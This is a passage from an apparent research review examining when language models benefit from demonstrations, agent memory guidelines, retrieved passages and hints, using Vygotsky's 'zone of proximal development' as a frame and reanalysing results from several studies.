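The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for the difference between what a child can do alone and what it can do with help. *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (Vygotsky, 2017), a new translation of a text from the 1930s, describes two children who both test at a mental age of seven but benefit differently from help. With leading questions and demonstrations, one solves problems meant for nine-year-olds, while the other solves problems only six months beyond its tested level.

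Vygotsky also expected children to later do alone what they first did with help. This expectation doesn't apply to a receiver whose weights stay fixed.

Cui and Sachan (2025), in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, applied the idea to eight Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The help consisted of eight solved examples, or demonstrations, which came from the dataset rather than from another model. The models answered 1,319 grade-school arithmetic questions and 6,703 questions about whether a text favours, opposes or is neutral towards some target. For each model, Cui and Sachan sorted the questions into three zones:

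- questions the model solves unaided
- questions it solves only with demonstrations
- questions it fails even with demonstrations

In the notation of the gain equation, these zones contain shares a, (1 − a)w and (1 − a)(1 − w) of the questions. The middle share is the gain if the demonstrations do no damage.

The sorting depends on which demonstrations a model sees, so Cui and Sachan looked for the best ones. For each question, they collected similar solved examples and some dissimilar ones. They then added examples one at a time, each time choosing the one that most raised the probability the model gave to the correct answer. This requires knowing the answer, so the results show how much examples could help, not how much they would help a user. A practical method that picks the most similar examples scored about 20 points lower on average. It also turned correct answers into wrong ones on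 up to 14% of the arithmetic questions and 18% of the others. For Llama-3-70B, this happened more often than wrong answers became correct.

The eight models mostly solved the same questions unaided, but they differed more in which questions they solved only with help. For each pair of models, Cui and Sachan divided the number of questions in both models' zones by the size of the smaller zone. On arithmetic, this overlap averaged 0.84 for questions solved unaided and 0.58 for questions solved only with demonstrations, where the lowest pair had an overlap of 0.21. They conclude that each model has its own zone. Some mismatch would arise even if every model found the same questions hard, because a strong model solves many questions unaided that a weak one solves only with help.

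### Predicting which questions help will reach

Cui and Sachan also tried to predict a model's success on a question without knowing which demonstrations it would see. They built their own version of item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing.

1. The simplest version gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty d. The probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − d), where σ converts logits into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time.
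2. A single ability implies that all models find the same questions hard. Cui and Sachan therefore replace it with a list of 32 skills for each model, and give each question a matching list α of how much it depends on each skill. The probability becomes σ(θ·α − d), where θ·α multiplies the matching entries and adds them up.
3. So far, the model can only estimate d and α for questions that models have already answered. A small neural network solves this by calculating both from the question's text.
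4. The last step adds a term for help:

P(correct) = σ(θ·α − d + g θᶜ·αᶜ)

Here g is 0 without demonstrations and 1 with them. The list θᶜ describes how well the model uses demonstrations, and αᶜ describes how much they help on the question.

The help term is measured in logits. Suppose it equals 1.5 on every question for some receiver. The receiver's accuracy then rises from 88% to 97% on an easy question, from 38% to 73% on a harder one, and from 2% to 8% on a very hard one. The scoring scale therefore produces a window across tasks for a single receiver, as it does across receivers for a single set of tasks.

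The estimated help varied with question difficulty. It tended to be larger for questions the model already found easier on arithmetic (correlations of 0.07 to 0.53 across the eight models), and for harder questions on opinions (−0.25 to −0.60). Cui and Sachan suggest that unaided success depends on what a model already knows, while success with demonstrations also depends on using the context. A question can therefore be hard for a model but easy to learn from examples.

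The predictions were scored by the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. For answers given with demonstrations, this probability was 0.821 on arithmetic and 0.662 on opinions. Across answers with and without help, the method correctly predicted whether an answer was right or wrong 77.9% of the time on arithmetic and 72.8% on opinions.

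Cui and Sachan fitted the versions without the help term only to unaided answers, yet these versions still reached up to 0.770 and 0.631 on answers with demonstrations. Much of what predicts success with help therefore also predicts success without it. Only the full version was fitted to answers with demonstrations, so the comparison may overstate the help term's advantage.

Cui and Sachan then used the predictions to decide when to give demonstrations. A model received them only if its predicted chance of success was below one threshold without them and above another with them. For six of the eight models, some pair of thresholds matched or beat always giving demonstrations on arithmetic, while using fewer input tokens. Cui and Sachan tried 99 values for each threshold and appear to report the best pairs on the same questions they used to choose them, so the benefit may be smaller on new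 questions. Selection worked particularly well for two models for which few questions required demonstrations and harmful demonstrations caused more losses, so much of the benefit probably came from withholding demonstrations that would have hurt.

### Memory in six agents

An IBM study, *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, compares receivers whose unaided scores vary widely. It uses AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine applications, such as email and payments, and about a hundred people who use them. An agent carries out requests by writing Python code that operates the applications. The main test has 168 tasks, and a task counts as solved only if the result passes every check.

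Each model attempted separate practice tasks and wrote one to three short lessons about each attempt. It then merged lessons that meant the same thing into guidelines. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, turned 147 attempts into 290 lessons and 191 guidelines. The table gives each model's gain when it received all of its own guidelines, and the net share of its failures that this removed.

| Model | Guidelines | Unaided score | Gain | Headroom closed |
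|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 207 | 92.3 | +2.9 | 38% |
| GLM-5 | 72 | 87.5 | 0.0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 191 | 79.8 | +9.5 | 47% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87 | 63.4 | +1.2 | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 199 | 39.9 | +11.3 | 19% |

Gemma's figures cover 164 of the tasks. The sixth model, Opus 4.6, received only a compressed set of 12 guidelines, and its score rose from 90.5% to 94.6%.

These gains do not form a window, because the weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, gained the most points, the next weakest, Gemma, gained almost nothing, and DeepSeek gained nearly as much as gpt-oss-120b. The study describes Gemma as too weak to apply memory, but gpt-oss-120b scored over 23 points lower than Gemma unaided and gained about nine times as much. A general lack of ability therefore cannot explain Gemma's result. Like Vygotsky's two children, models can differ in how they respond to help in ways their unaided scores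 do not show.

The study also calls GLM-5 saturated, which is doubtful because GPT-5.5 failed fewer tasks than GLM-5 (13 compared with 21) and still gained. In a second experiment with CUGA, IBM's own agent software, GLM-5.3-Flash started at 87.8%, almost the same score as GLM-5, and gained 5.4 points from 164 guidelines. GPT-4.1 started lower, at 71.0%, and gained only 1.4 points in the same software.

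Every model in the study wrote its own guidelines, so both the guidelines and their source changed along with the model using them. Gemma may be poor at using guidelines, or the 87 it wrote may be unhelpful to any model. Giving Gemma's guidelines to gpt-oss-120b, and gpt-oss-120b's to Gemma, would distinguish these explanations.

Most results also come from a single run. When the IBM team repeated identical DeepSeek runs, about 32 of the 168 tasks changed result, though the total barely changed. The team treats differences below about five tasks as noise, but this threshold is lenient. If the 32 changes are independent, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 5.7 tasks. DeepSeek's gain of 16 tasks is then 2.8 standard deviations above zero, and gpt-oss-120b's gain of 19 is about 3.4 if its results vary as much. GPT-5.5's gain of five tasks is less than one standard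 deviation above zero. Only two of the five gains are therefore clearly above zero, and the three-task gap between those two could easily be due to chance.

### How many guidelines to give

The IBM team's main conclusion is that a strong model keeps improving as guidelines are added to the agent's memory, while a weak one does better with a small selection.

| Model | Guidelines given | Score |
|---|---|---|
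| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47 | 85.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 191 | 89.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 39.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24 | 53.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 29 | 55.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 199 | 51.2 |

DeepSeek's steps are only two to six tasks each, but all go in the same direction. The larger sets also differ in content. A model wrote the 12 guidelines as a summary when the team asked for a few highly relevant rules. The set of 47 contains guidelines that at least two lessons support, and the full set adds 144 that each came from a single lesson. The study attributes much of the gain to these one-off lessons, which a summary tends to leave out.

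GLM-5.3-Flash showed the same pattern with two runs per condition. It gained 0.6 points from its 29 best-supported guidelines and 5.4 from all 164. Both runs with the full set scored higher than the other four runs.

The evidence that too much memory holds back a weak model is weaker. The score of 55.4 for gpt-oss-120b is the average of two runs and is seven tasks above the single run with all 199 guidelines. If gpt-oss-120b's scores are as noisy as DeepSeek's, that gap is about 1.4 standard deviations. The team also chose this set-up as the best of four on the same test tasks, which biases its score upward. The gap between 24 and 199 guidelines is only four tasks. Still, the results suggest that gpt-oss-120b gained little or nothing from the other 175 guidelines, whereas DeepSeek continued to improve.

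Relevance changed along with quantity, because each task's set of about 29 combined a fixed core with guidelines from similar practice tasks. The model's one-off lessons may also have been worse than DeepSeek's, in which case the limit was its ability to write lessons rather than to use them.

Another memory system, ACE, gave gpt-oss-120b everything it had stored, and the model scored 54.8%, about as high as with the selected set. ACE used a different prompt template, so the comparison is imperfect, but the result is still evidence against a general rule that weak models need less memory. ACE also used almost seven times as many tokens per task, so selection may be worthwhile just to save tokens.

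Adding more guidelines also raises the chance of including a harmful one. Several of DeepSeek's lessons supported the rule that an agent reading a long list should keep requesting pages until one contains fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the application returned five items per page by default, so the agent stopped after the first page and failed a task that it had solved without memory. The team reworded the rule to set the limit explicitly and continue until a page was empty, and the agent solved the task again. A guideline supported by many lessons can still be wrong, because the model may have drawn the same incorrect conclusion many times.

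Spending more to produce the help does not reliably increase the gain either. In *Studying Without a Syllabus* (Samuel, Ursekar and colleagues, 2026), other models explored an environment in advance, without seeing the test tasks, and left notes, scripts or indexes for Claude Haiku 4.5. Raising the exploration budget from $1 to $50 brought no sustained improvement on two of three benchmarks. On the other, which covers legal documents, two methods' scores rose, from 27.1% to 34.8% and from 24.9% to 33.2%, but a third method's score stayed roughly flat after $5.

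### Easy, medium and hard tasks

AppWorld labels its tasks by difficulty, so the IBM results can show at which difficulty levels a model gains. The benchmark also groups variants of the same request into scenarios, and scenario completion requires solving every variant. The table gives scores without and with each model's best memory set-up. Opus's figures come from a separate challenge set of 417 tasks.

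| Model | Difficulty | Tasks solved | Gain | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Easy | 93.0 → 94.7 | +1.7 | 84.2 → 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Medium | 81.2 → 97.9 | +16.7 | 62.5 → 93.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Hard | 66.7 → 77.8 | +11.1 | 47.6 → 66.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Easy | 66.7 → 82.5 | +15.8 | 42.1 → 57.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medium | 35.4 → 56.2 | +20.8 | 18.8 → 50.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Hard | 19.1 → 31.8 | +12.7 | 4.8 → 9.5 |
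| Opus 4.6 | Easy | 73.6 → 95.8 | +22.2 | 66.7 → 91.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | Medium | 72.0 → 78.0 | +6.0 | 58.0 → 70.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Hard | 73.3 → 83.1 | +9.8 | 61.5 → 72.3 |

DeepSeek's results look like a window across task difficulty, with the largest benefit on medium tasks. It had only four failures on the easy tasks and repaired a net one of them, compared with eight of nine on the medium tasks and seven of 21 on the hard ones. The gain in logits was also largest on the medium tasks, at 2.4 compared with 0.3 on the easy tasks and 0.6 on the hard ones, so the scoring scale did not create the peak. The IBM team suggests that guidelines mainly rescue attempts that were almost right. The samples are small, however, and the rise in scenario completion from 62.5% to 93.8% is a difference of five scenarios out of 16.

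The study concludes that capable models gain most on medium tasks and that guidelines can't improve a weak model's performance on hard ones, but the rest of the table fits this poorly. The weak model, gpt-oss-120b, also gained most on medium tasks, including the same five scenarios. Measured in logits, its gains were 0.85 on both easy and medium tasks and 0.68 on hard ones, so its guidelines helped about equally at every level.

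On the hard tasks, gpt-oss-120b gained more points than DeepSeek did. Only its scenario completion stayed near zero, largely because a model must solve all three variants to complete a scenario. If successes were independent, a model that solves 32% of tasks would complete about 3% of scenarios.

Opus 4.6, a capable model, gained most on the easy tasks. It solved 72% to 74% of the tasks in each difficulty group without help, so AppWorld's labels do not describe which tasks are hard for Opus. A medium label is therefore a poor guide to whether help will benefit a particular model.

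Comparing Opus's results on the two test sets shows the effect of difficulty more clearly, because Opus received only the compressed set of 12 guidelines. It gained 4.1 points on the 168 ordinary tasks. On the challenge set, the figures in the table imply a gain of 10.6 points, from 72.9% to 83.5%. In logits, the gains are almost identical (0.62 and 0.63). The guidelines therefore appear to have helped Opus equally on both sets, with a larger gain in points on the challenge set because scores there had more room to rise.

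Samuel and colleagues also held the receiver fixed and compared difficulty levels. The table shows how much Haiku 4.5 gained on AppWorld from four ways of exploring the environment in advance.

| Difficulty | Unaided score | Practice tasks | Document index | Free exploration | Free exploration with ready-made methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.1 | −0.2 | −2.3 | +10.1 | +7.4 |
| Medium | 46.5 | +18.3 | +4.9 | +13.4 | +13.9 |
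| Hard | 49.2 | +7.4 | +8.5 | +13.4 | +9.2 |

Of the four methods, two helped most on medium tasks, one helped most on hard tasks, and one helped equally on both. On a data-analysis benchmark, free exploration with ready-made methods added 18.5 points on hard tasks and 1.5 on easy ones, where Haiku already scored 79.2%. That high starting score explains only part of the difference, since the same gain in logits as on the hard tasks would have added about 10 points on the easy ones.

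On a third benchmark, which involves searching office documents, the gains hardly differed between easy and hard tasks. Samuel and colleagues conclude that the gains follow no universal pattern by difficulty. Their analysis by difficulty was exploratory, and they did not correct for the number of groups they examined.

The timing of help may matter more on hard tasks, because an agent's needs change over a long run. *Just-in-Time Skill Retrieval via Long-Horizon State Tracking* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared choosing skills once at the start of an AppWorld task with choosing them again during it. Choosing again increased the share of decision points where a suitable skill was available from 11.5% to 38.5%. It raised task completion by 2.9 points on easy tasks and 5.6 on medium ones, but lowered it by 2.1 on hard ones.

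They suggest that a skill can match the current step and still conflict with earlier progress. For example, an agent might receive instructions for looking up a passport number that it has already saved. The loss on hard tasks amounts to only one or two tasks, so it is weak evidence of harm. But the agent solved no more of the hard tasks even when a suitable skill was available more than three times as often.

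## Retrieved documents

A retrieval system searches a collection of documents for passages that match a question and puts the best ones in the receiver's prompt. The receiver answers using those passages and what it learned in training. The provider is usually a document collection and a search program, not another model, and it mostly supplies facts. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* that retrieved text barely changed models' performance on arithmetic word problems, which already contain the facts needed to solve them.

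Smaller models know fewer facts, especially rare ones. Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) tested ten models, from 60 million parameters up to GPT-4, on 14,837 questions about facts from Wikipedia in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*. They sorted the questions by how often Wikipedia mentions the subject together with the relation asked about, such as a person together with where they studied. When that count exceeded 1,000, even a model with 770 million parameters answered up to 80% of the questions correctly without retrieved documents. The gap between small and large models was much wider for rarer facts, although large models also did worse on them. Much of the additional room for retrieved documents to help a small model is therefore in obscure facts.

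### How SePer estimates the benefit

Dai and colleagues claim that medium-size models gain most, based on a measure called SePer ("semantic perplexity"). Despite its name, SePer is the probability of a right answer. They estimate it from ten sampled answers, once with the passages and once without. They group the answers by meaning, using a smaller model trained to detect whether one text implies another, so "Linda Davis" and "the singer was Linda Davis" go in the same group. They then add up the probabilities that the receiver assigned to the answers in the group that matches the reference answer. In another version, each answer gets partial credit according to how strongly it implies the reference.

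One example question is whether a mosque and a mansion in Istanbul are in the same neighbourhood. They are not, but the unaided model said yes all ten times. A passage about the mosque raised the estimated probability of the right answer by 0.10, and a passage about the mansion raised it by 0.15. Both together raised it by 0.70, so most of the benefit came from combining them.

To check the measure, Dai and colleagues compared it with human labels of which passages were useful. The correlation was 0.53 to 0.91 on questions that need one passage and 0.46 to 0.66 on questions that need several. They ran this check on a 7B receiver, so it does not show that the measure is equally accurate for larger ones.

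### Three sizes of Llama 2

The receivers were the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so "medium-size" here means 13B. The table covers the five datasets for which Dai and colleagues give exact figures. For these figures, the models received the top five passages from a search method called E5. Scores and gains are SePer probabilities multiplied by 100. Recall is the percentage of questions for which the search found relevant text.

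| Dataset | Question type | Recall | Unaided score, 7B / 13B / 70B | Gain, 7B | Gain, 13B | Gain, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | One step | 77 | 35.6 / 38.9 / 48.4 | +20.1 | +17.4 | +13.6 |
| TriviaQA | One step | 78 | 58.1 / 63.6 / 75.5 | +13.3 | +9.1 | +2.8 |
| PopQA | One step | 73 | 27.1 / 28.4 / 35.7 | +24.1 | +24.4 | +21.4 |
| HotpotQA | Several steps | 53 | 29.4 / 29.7 / 40.5 | +12.7 | +11.7 | +12.2 |
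| 2WikiMultihopQA | Several steps | 38 | 36.2 / 33.3 / 36.5 | +2.7 | +6.0 | +6.2 |

These figures do not show a consistent window. The 13B model gained the most only on PopQA, by 0.3 points. Dai and colleagues also tried six other search methods, for a total of 35 combinations of dataset and method. With five passages, the 7B model gained the most in 19 combinations, the 13B in eight and the 70B in five, with three ties. The chart behind their claim includes other datasets, such as MS MARCO, so the 13B model may have done better on those.

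Many of the differences are also too small to interpret. Each figure is an average over at most 1,000 questions. If the benefit has a standard deviation of 40 points across questions, each gain has a standard error of about 1.3 points. In that case, the three models' gains on HotpotQA are practically equal.

The decline on Natural Questions and TriviaQA is much clearer, and the percentage scale does not explain it. In logits, the gain still falls as the models get larger, from 0.82 to 0.70 to 0.55 on Natural Questions and from 0.59 to 0.42 to 0.16 on TriviaQA. Both datasets are evidence for the falling side of the window, but neither has a rising side within this range of model sizes.

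Dai and colleagues attributed a peak at medium size to medium-size models knowing less than larger ones and absorbing passages better than smaller ones, but they did not test these two reasons separately. Their tables support the first reason, since the 13B model scored 3 to 12 points below the 70B when both were unaided. The second has weaker support. The 13B model scored higher than the 7B on four of the five datasets unaided, but slightly lower on all five when E5 supplied a single passage, so any advantage in absorbing information did not show with one passage.

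### Likelihood and accuracy below three billion parameters

Singh and colleagues studied much smaller receivers and found opposite trends depending on how they measured the gain. They trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on different amounts of the same web text. They then compared each model's results with and without five retrieved passages.

Their main measure was the perplexity of the right answer, which is lower when the model finds that answer more probable. Leaving out constants that only set the units, they fitted the reduction in perplexity from retrieval with the formula

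reduction = C × N^(−δ) × (D/N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR)

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and R the number of tokens in the document collection. The other symbols are constants fitted to each benchmark. If δ is positive, smaller models gain more, and if ζ is positive, so do models with less training per parameter. Both δ and ζ were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks. On Natural Questions, δ was about 0.60, so a model with a tenth of the parameters and the same training per parameter would gain about four times as much.

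The perplexity scale probably accounts for some of this difference. Perplexity is an exponential, so if a passage makes the right answer more probable by the same factor for every model, it reduces their perplexities by the same percentage, which is a larger absolute drop for a model that starts higher. For example, a 9.5% reduction lowers a weak model's perplexity from 6 to 5.43 and a strong model's from 2 to 1.81, so the weak model's drop is three times as large.

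When Singh and colleagues fitted the same formula to accuracy, the trend reversed. On all six multiple-choice benchmarks with stable fits, larger models and models with more training per parameter gained more. They attribute the reversal to competition between answer options, because raising the probability of the right answer changes a model's choice only if that answer becomes the most probable.

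Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.1% and a wrong one 0.4%. If a retrieved passage triples the first probability and doubles the second, the model still chooses the wrong option. A large model might start at 20% and 22% and end at 24% and 23%, so its answer becomes correct even though its perplexity improves much less than the small model's.

Retrieval can also help when the retrieved text was in the model's training data. In the same study, for models of 728 million parameters or more, passages from training data improved perplexity by 72% to 92% as much as passages from unseen text. A model may be unable to recall a fact from its training data without a retrieved passage.

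### Gold and noisy passages

Retrieving the wrong passage can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. In an example from Maekawa and colleagues, GPT-3.5 correctly stated that George H. W. Bush attended Yale, but changed its answer to Texas A&M University after a search returned a passage about his presidential library there. An experimenter can measure how well a receiver uses retrieved text by supplying a gold passage, an oracle artefact that contains the answer, instead of relying on search.

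*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) compares gold passages with noisy ones from an ordinary search. The search collection held only about 2% of English Wikipedia, so the noisy passages were often irrelevant, and the top five results contained the answer for 16% of questions. Pandey sorted each model's questions by whether it had answered them correctly unaided, which gives uptake and damage directly. The gold results cover 756 questions.

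| Model | Unaided score | Uptake, gold | Damage, gold | Gain, gold | Uptake, noisy | Damage, noisy | Gain, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 1.3 | 0.0% | 100.0% | −1.3 | 0.0% | 100.0% | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 | 10.0% | 57.0% | +4.0 | 4.6% | 64.0% | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.6 | 12.8% | 45.6% | +4.9 | 6.2% | 53.6% | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.5 | 14.6% | 41.6% | +4.2 | 8.0% | 51.2% | −2.9 |

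The gains with gold passages can be calculated from the other columns using the gain equation. Uptake rises and damage falls with model size, as the rising side of the window requires. But the three Qwen models gained nearly the same amount, because the larger ones also had fewer failures to fix and more right answers to lose. Only the 360M model clearly failed to benefit. It produced incoherent text with every passage. Its damage rate is based on only 11 questions.

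With noisy passages, the 7B model lost the most points despite having the lowest damage rate, because it had more correct answers to lose. A larger loss for a larger model therefore does not by itself show that the model is easier to mislead.

The scoring and the choice of passages may explain much of the low uptake in this test. Pandey required an exact match with the reference answer, so "the Eiffel Tower was constructed between 1887 and 1889" counted as wrong when the reference was "1889". Accepting such answers would raise the 7B model's uptake from 14.6% to about 21%. Exact matching could also exaggerate the damage done by passages if they led models to give longer answers to questions they could already answer correctly.

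A gold passage also only had to contain the answer's words, so some gold passages may not have answered the question. That might explain some of the refusals, which made up 24% of the 7B model's failures. Pandey found that discarding the lowest-scoring 15% of the gold passages changed results by no more than a point, but some of the remaining passages could still have the same problem.

Dai and colleagues found that an older 7B model made better use of passages. Llama-2-7B scored 35.6 on Natural Questions unaided and gained 14.8 points when given one passage retrieved by E5. Its uptake must have been at least 23%, even though E5's top result was relevant for only 57% of the questions. The two tests differ in more than the models that received the passages, because Dai and colleagues gave credit for answers with the right meaning and the four models in Pandey's table ran in a compressed 4-bit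 form.

Their results also show how passage quality affects models of different sizes. The next table compares E5 with BM25, a keyword search, when each supplied one passage per question on Natural Questions.

| Search method | Recall | Gain, 7B | Gain, 13B | Gain, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 25 | −7.4 | −11.8 | −13.7 |
| E5 | 57 | +14.8 | +10.0 | +7.1 |

Switching from BM25 to E5 raised each of the three models' scores by 21 to 22 points, so their gains from retrieval differed mainly because of how much they knew without it. With BM25, the 70B model lost the most points, but the 13B lost the largest share of its unaided score (30%, compared with 28% for the 70B and 21% for the 7B).

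A system can avoid some of this damage by searching only when the model is unlikely to know the answer. Maekawa and colleagues improved question answering by up to 10.1% by choosing between retrieval and the model's own memory according to how common the fact was. Telling the model to choose for itself may not work. Qwen2.5-3B scored 12.5% when Pandey instructed it to use the retrieved passages only if they helped. It scored 12.0% when told to answer from the passages and 19.5% without any.

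### How many passages a model can use

Retrieving more passages raises the chance of including the right one, but it also gives the receiver more irrelevant text to ignore. *Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026) tested this trade-off on 7,929 multiple-choice questions about UK public health guidance. The 11 models tested received between one and ten passages from the documents used to write the questions.

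Most of the models did best with three to five passages. Only Llama-3.3-70B continued to improve with ten, and the gain was slight. The first five passages included the right one about 95% of the time, so the next five mostly added noise. Larger models were also less sensitive to where the right passage appeared in the list. However, Llama-3.3-70B had written the benchmark's questions, so its results may not be typical of large models.

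In the figures from Dai and colleagues, larger models also benefited more from additional passages. Increasing the number of passages from one to ten raised the 7B model's gain by an average of 4.5 points, the 13B's by 7.1 and the 70B's by 9.0. These averages exclude TriviaQA, whose published gains for ten passages appear to contain a copying error.

On PopQA, the model that gained most depended on the number of passages. With one passage, the 7B gained 20.3 points, the 13B 18.2 and the 70B 12.8. With ten, the gains were 24.1, 25.1 and 23.3, so the 13B was narrowly ahead. The second part of Dai and colleagues' explanation, that larger models absorb text better, may therefore matter mainly when there is a lot of text.

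Even large models had trouble leaving out irrelevant material when they wrote their own answers. Feldman and colleagues gave the models up to 15 passages and no answer options, and an AI judge compared each answer with the one passage the question was based on. Only 64% of the best model's answers added nothing beyond that passage. Some of the additions may have been correct, since the judge did not have the rest of the guidance.

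### Size range and question type

Much of the disagreement over which models gain most may come from differences in the model sizes studied. Below 3B, Singh and colleagues found larger accuracy gains in larger models, and Pandey found that uptake rose with model size up to 7B. From 7B to 70B, Dai and colleagues found that gains on one-step questions mostly shrank. Together, these trends suggest a capability window that peaks at a few billion parameters.

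But the trends can't simply be joined, because models of the same size aren't comparable across the studies. Singh and colleagues trained their own models on at most 100 billion tokens, far less text than Qwen2.5 or Llama 2 was trained on. The studies also used different questions, passages and scoring rules, and any of these differences could shift the apparent peak or create one.

Feldman and colleagues tested models on both sides of the supposed peak with the same questions and documents. At their best settings, Gemma-3-1B scored 66.4%, Gemma-3-4B 95.6% and Llama-3.3-70B 99.5%. These scores are all with retrieval, so they do not directly show how much each model gained from it. The 4B model gained more than the 70B if its unaided score was more than 3.9 points lower, which is likely given the difference in size. Whether the 1B model gained less than the 4B depends on how far apart their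 unaided scores were. The 4B model's score shows that a small model can make good use of passages, at least when they clearly answer the question and the model only has to choose an option.

The type of question may matter as much as model size. The smallest Llama 2 model, the 7B, gained the most on two of the three one-step datasets, where a model can often copy the answer from a passage. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where a model has to combine facts from several passages, the two larger models gained more than twice as much as the 7B. All three models started within about three points of each other, so unequal room for improvement can't explain the difference.

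That dataset also had the lowest recall, at 38%. The larger models may have been better at combining facts, ignoring irrelevant passages, or filling in facts that the search missed. Giving all three models every passage they needed and no irrelevant ones would test the first explanation separately from the other two.

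## Hints, explanations and reasoning traces

Retrieved passages mostly supply facts, whereas hints, explanations and reasoning traces supply part of the reasoning. These three differ in how much they leave the receiving model to work out. After a general hint, the model still has to find the solution, but a complete reasoning trace often states the answer, so the model only has to copy it.

### From a general hint to a full solution

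Consider the problem of finding the positive whole number n for which n² + 6n + 1018 is a perfect square. One solution takes five steps:

1. Decide to complete the square.
2. Call the perfect square k² and rearrange the equation to (k − n − 3)(k + n + 3) = 1009.
3. Notice that 1009 is prime, so the two factors must be 1 and 1009.
4. Solve for n + 3, which is 504.
5. Subtract 3 to get n = 501.

A provider can stop after any of these steps and leave the rest to the receiver. Suppose a weak receiver has a 50% chance of completing each remaining step, a middling one 80% and a strong one 95%. Without help, they solve 3.1%, 32.8% and 77.4% of problems like this one. The table gives their gains in percentage points.

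| The artefact ends with | Steps left | Weak | Middling | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Complete the square" | 4 | +3.1 | +8.2 | +4.1 |
| The factored equation | 3 | +9.4 | +18.4 | +8.4 |
| The factors 1 and 1009 | 2 | +21.9 | +31.2 | +12.9 |
| n + 3 = 504 | 1 | +46.9 | +47.2 | +17.6 |
| n = 501 | 0 | +96.9 | +67.2 | +22.6 |

The middling receiver gains the most from the general hint. The weak receiver's gain catches up as the artefact covers more of the solution, and it is the largest once the artefact includes the answer. Across all possible abilities, the receiver that gains the most has an unaided score of 33% if the provider supplies one step, 22% if it supplies three, and 13% if it supplies four. If the provider supplies all five, each receiver's gain equals its headroom, so the window has no lower edge.

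The more of the answer an artefact contains, the weaker the receiver that can use it. The strong receiver still has the highest score at every stage before the full solution, as in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. But the steps of real problems are not equally hard. If most models can do the algebra but seldom think of completing the square, a three-word hint helps them nearly as much as the full solution.

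Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, measured how accuracy depends on the share of a worked solution that a model sees. They took 100 maths problems and sampled 100 answers at each hint length. On a hard problem, accuracy typically stays near zero until the hint reaches the critical steps, then rises steeply and levels off near 100%. They fitted the curve

accuracy = b + (1 − b) / (1 + e^(−k(p + μ)))

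Here p is the share of the solution shown, b is the chance of guessing the answer, k sets how steeply accuracy rises, and μ is the model's ability relative to the problem's difficulty. A more capable model has a higher μ and needs a shorter hint to reach the same accuracy.

If guessing never works and k is the same for every receiver, a hint of length p adds kp logits to every receiver's score. This is the equal-help case, where the receiver that gains the most points starts kp/2 logits below 50%. With k = 10, showing 20% of the solution most helps a receiver that starts at 27%, and showing 60% most helps one that starts at about 5%. The fitted curves varied in steepness, so real hints will not help all receivers equally, but the formula gives the same general result as the five-step example.

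### Keeping the answer out of the artefact

When a hint, explanation or reasoning trace contains the answer, a high score may show only that the receiving model can find and copy that answer. Researchers call this answer leakage and control for it in several ways.

One method is to forbid the provider from stating the answer and then check its hints. Hossain, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HintMR*, had GPT-5.2 write hints for maths problems, usually with the full solution in view. They told it not to reveal the final answer or later steps, and people reviewed the hints. But each problem had an average of 8 to 14 hints, depending on the benchmark, which the receiver got one after another. Together, that many hints can come close to a worked solution. In the example above, "n + 3 = 504" would pass a check for the number 501, though it leaves only a subtraction to do.

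With reasoning traces, an experimenter can instead cut the text before the answer appears. Roytburg and colleagues found where the correct answer first appeared in each trace and ranked the providers again using only the text before that point. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the originals, so leaked answers were not the main reason that some providers' traces helped more.

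Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, kept the leaked answers but recorded where they appeared, then checked whether receivers succeeded before or after that point. For numerical answers, they searched the trace for the correct number. This can place the leak too early, because the same number may appear in an intermediate calculation. For puzzles whose answers have several parts, they also counted how many parts had appeared in the trace, since a receiver can benefit from a partial answer.

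### Explanations and the ability to interpret them

Early studies suggested that small models could not use explanations. In *Can language models learn from explanations in context?*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) added explanations to the example questions and answers in a prompt. Across 40 difficult tasks, the explanations helped more than the matched control text did, but only large models benefited.

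*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) proposes conditions under which explanations help a model. Hase and Bansal trained models to retrieve explanations of earlier examples. On an artificial task, these models exceeded 95% accuracy, while models without explanations stayed below 65%, but the same method brought no improvement on three existing datasets. One condition is that the model must be able to interpret an explanation, so a relevant and correct explanation can still be useless to a model that cannot connect it to the task.

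*Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) studied pairs of models in which a teacher could explain only a limited share of the questions to a weaker student. The student did better when the teacher explained the questions where it predicted an explanation would change the student's result. Tailoring the explanations to the student also helped, so the best explanation of a given question depended on which student received it.

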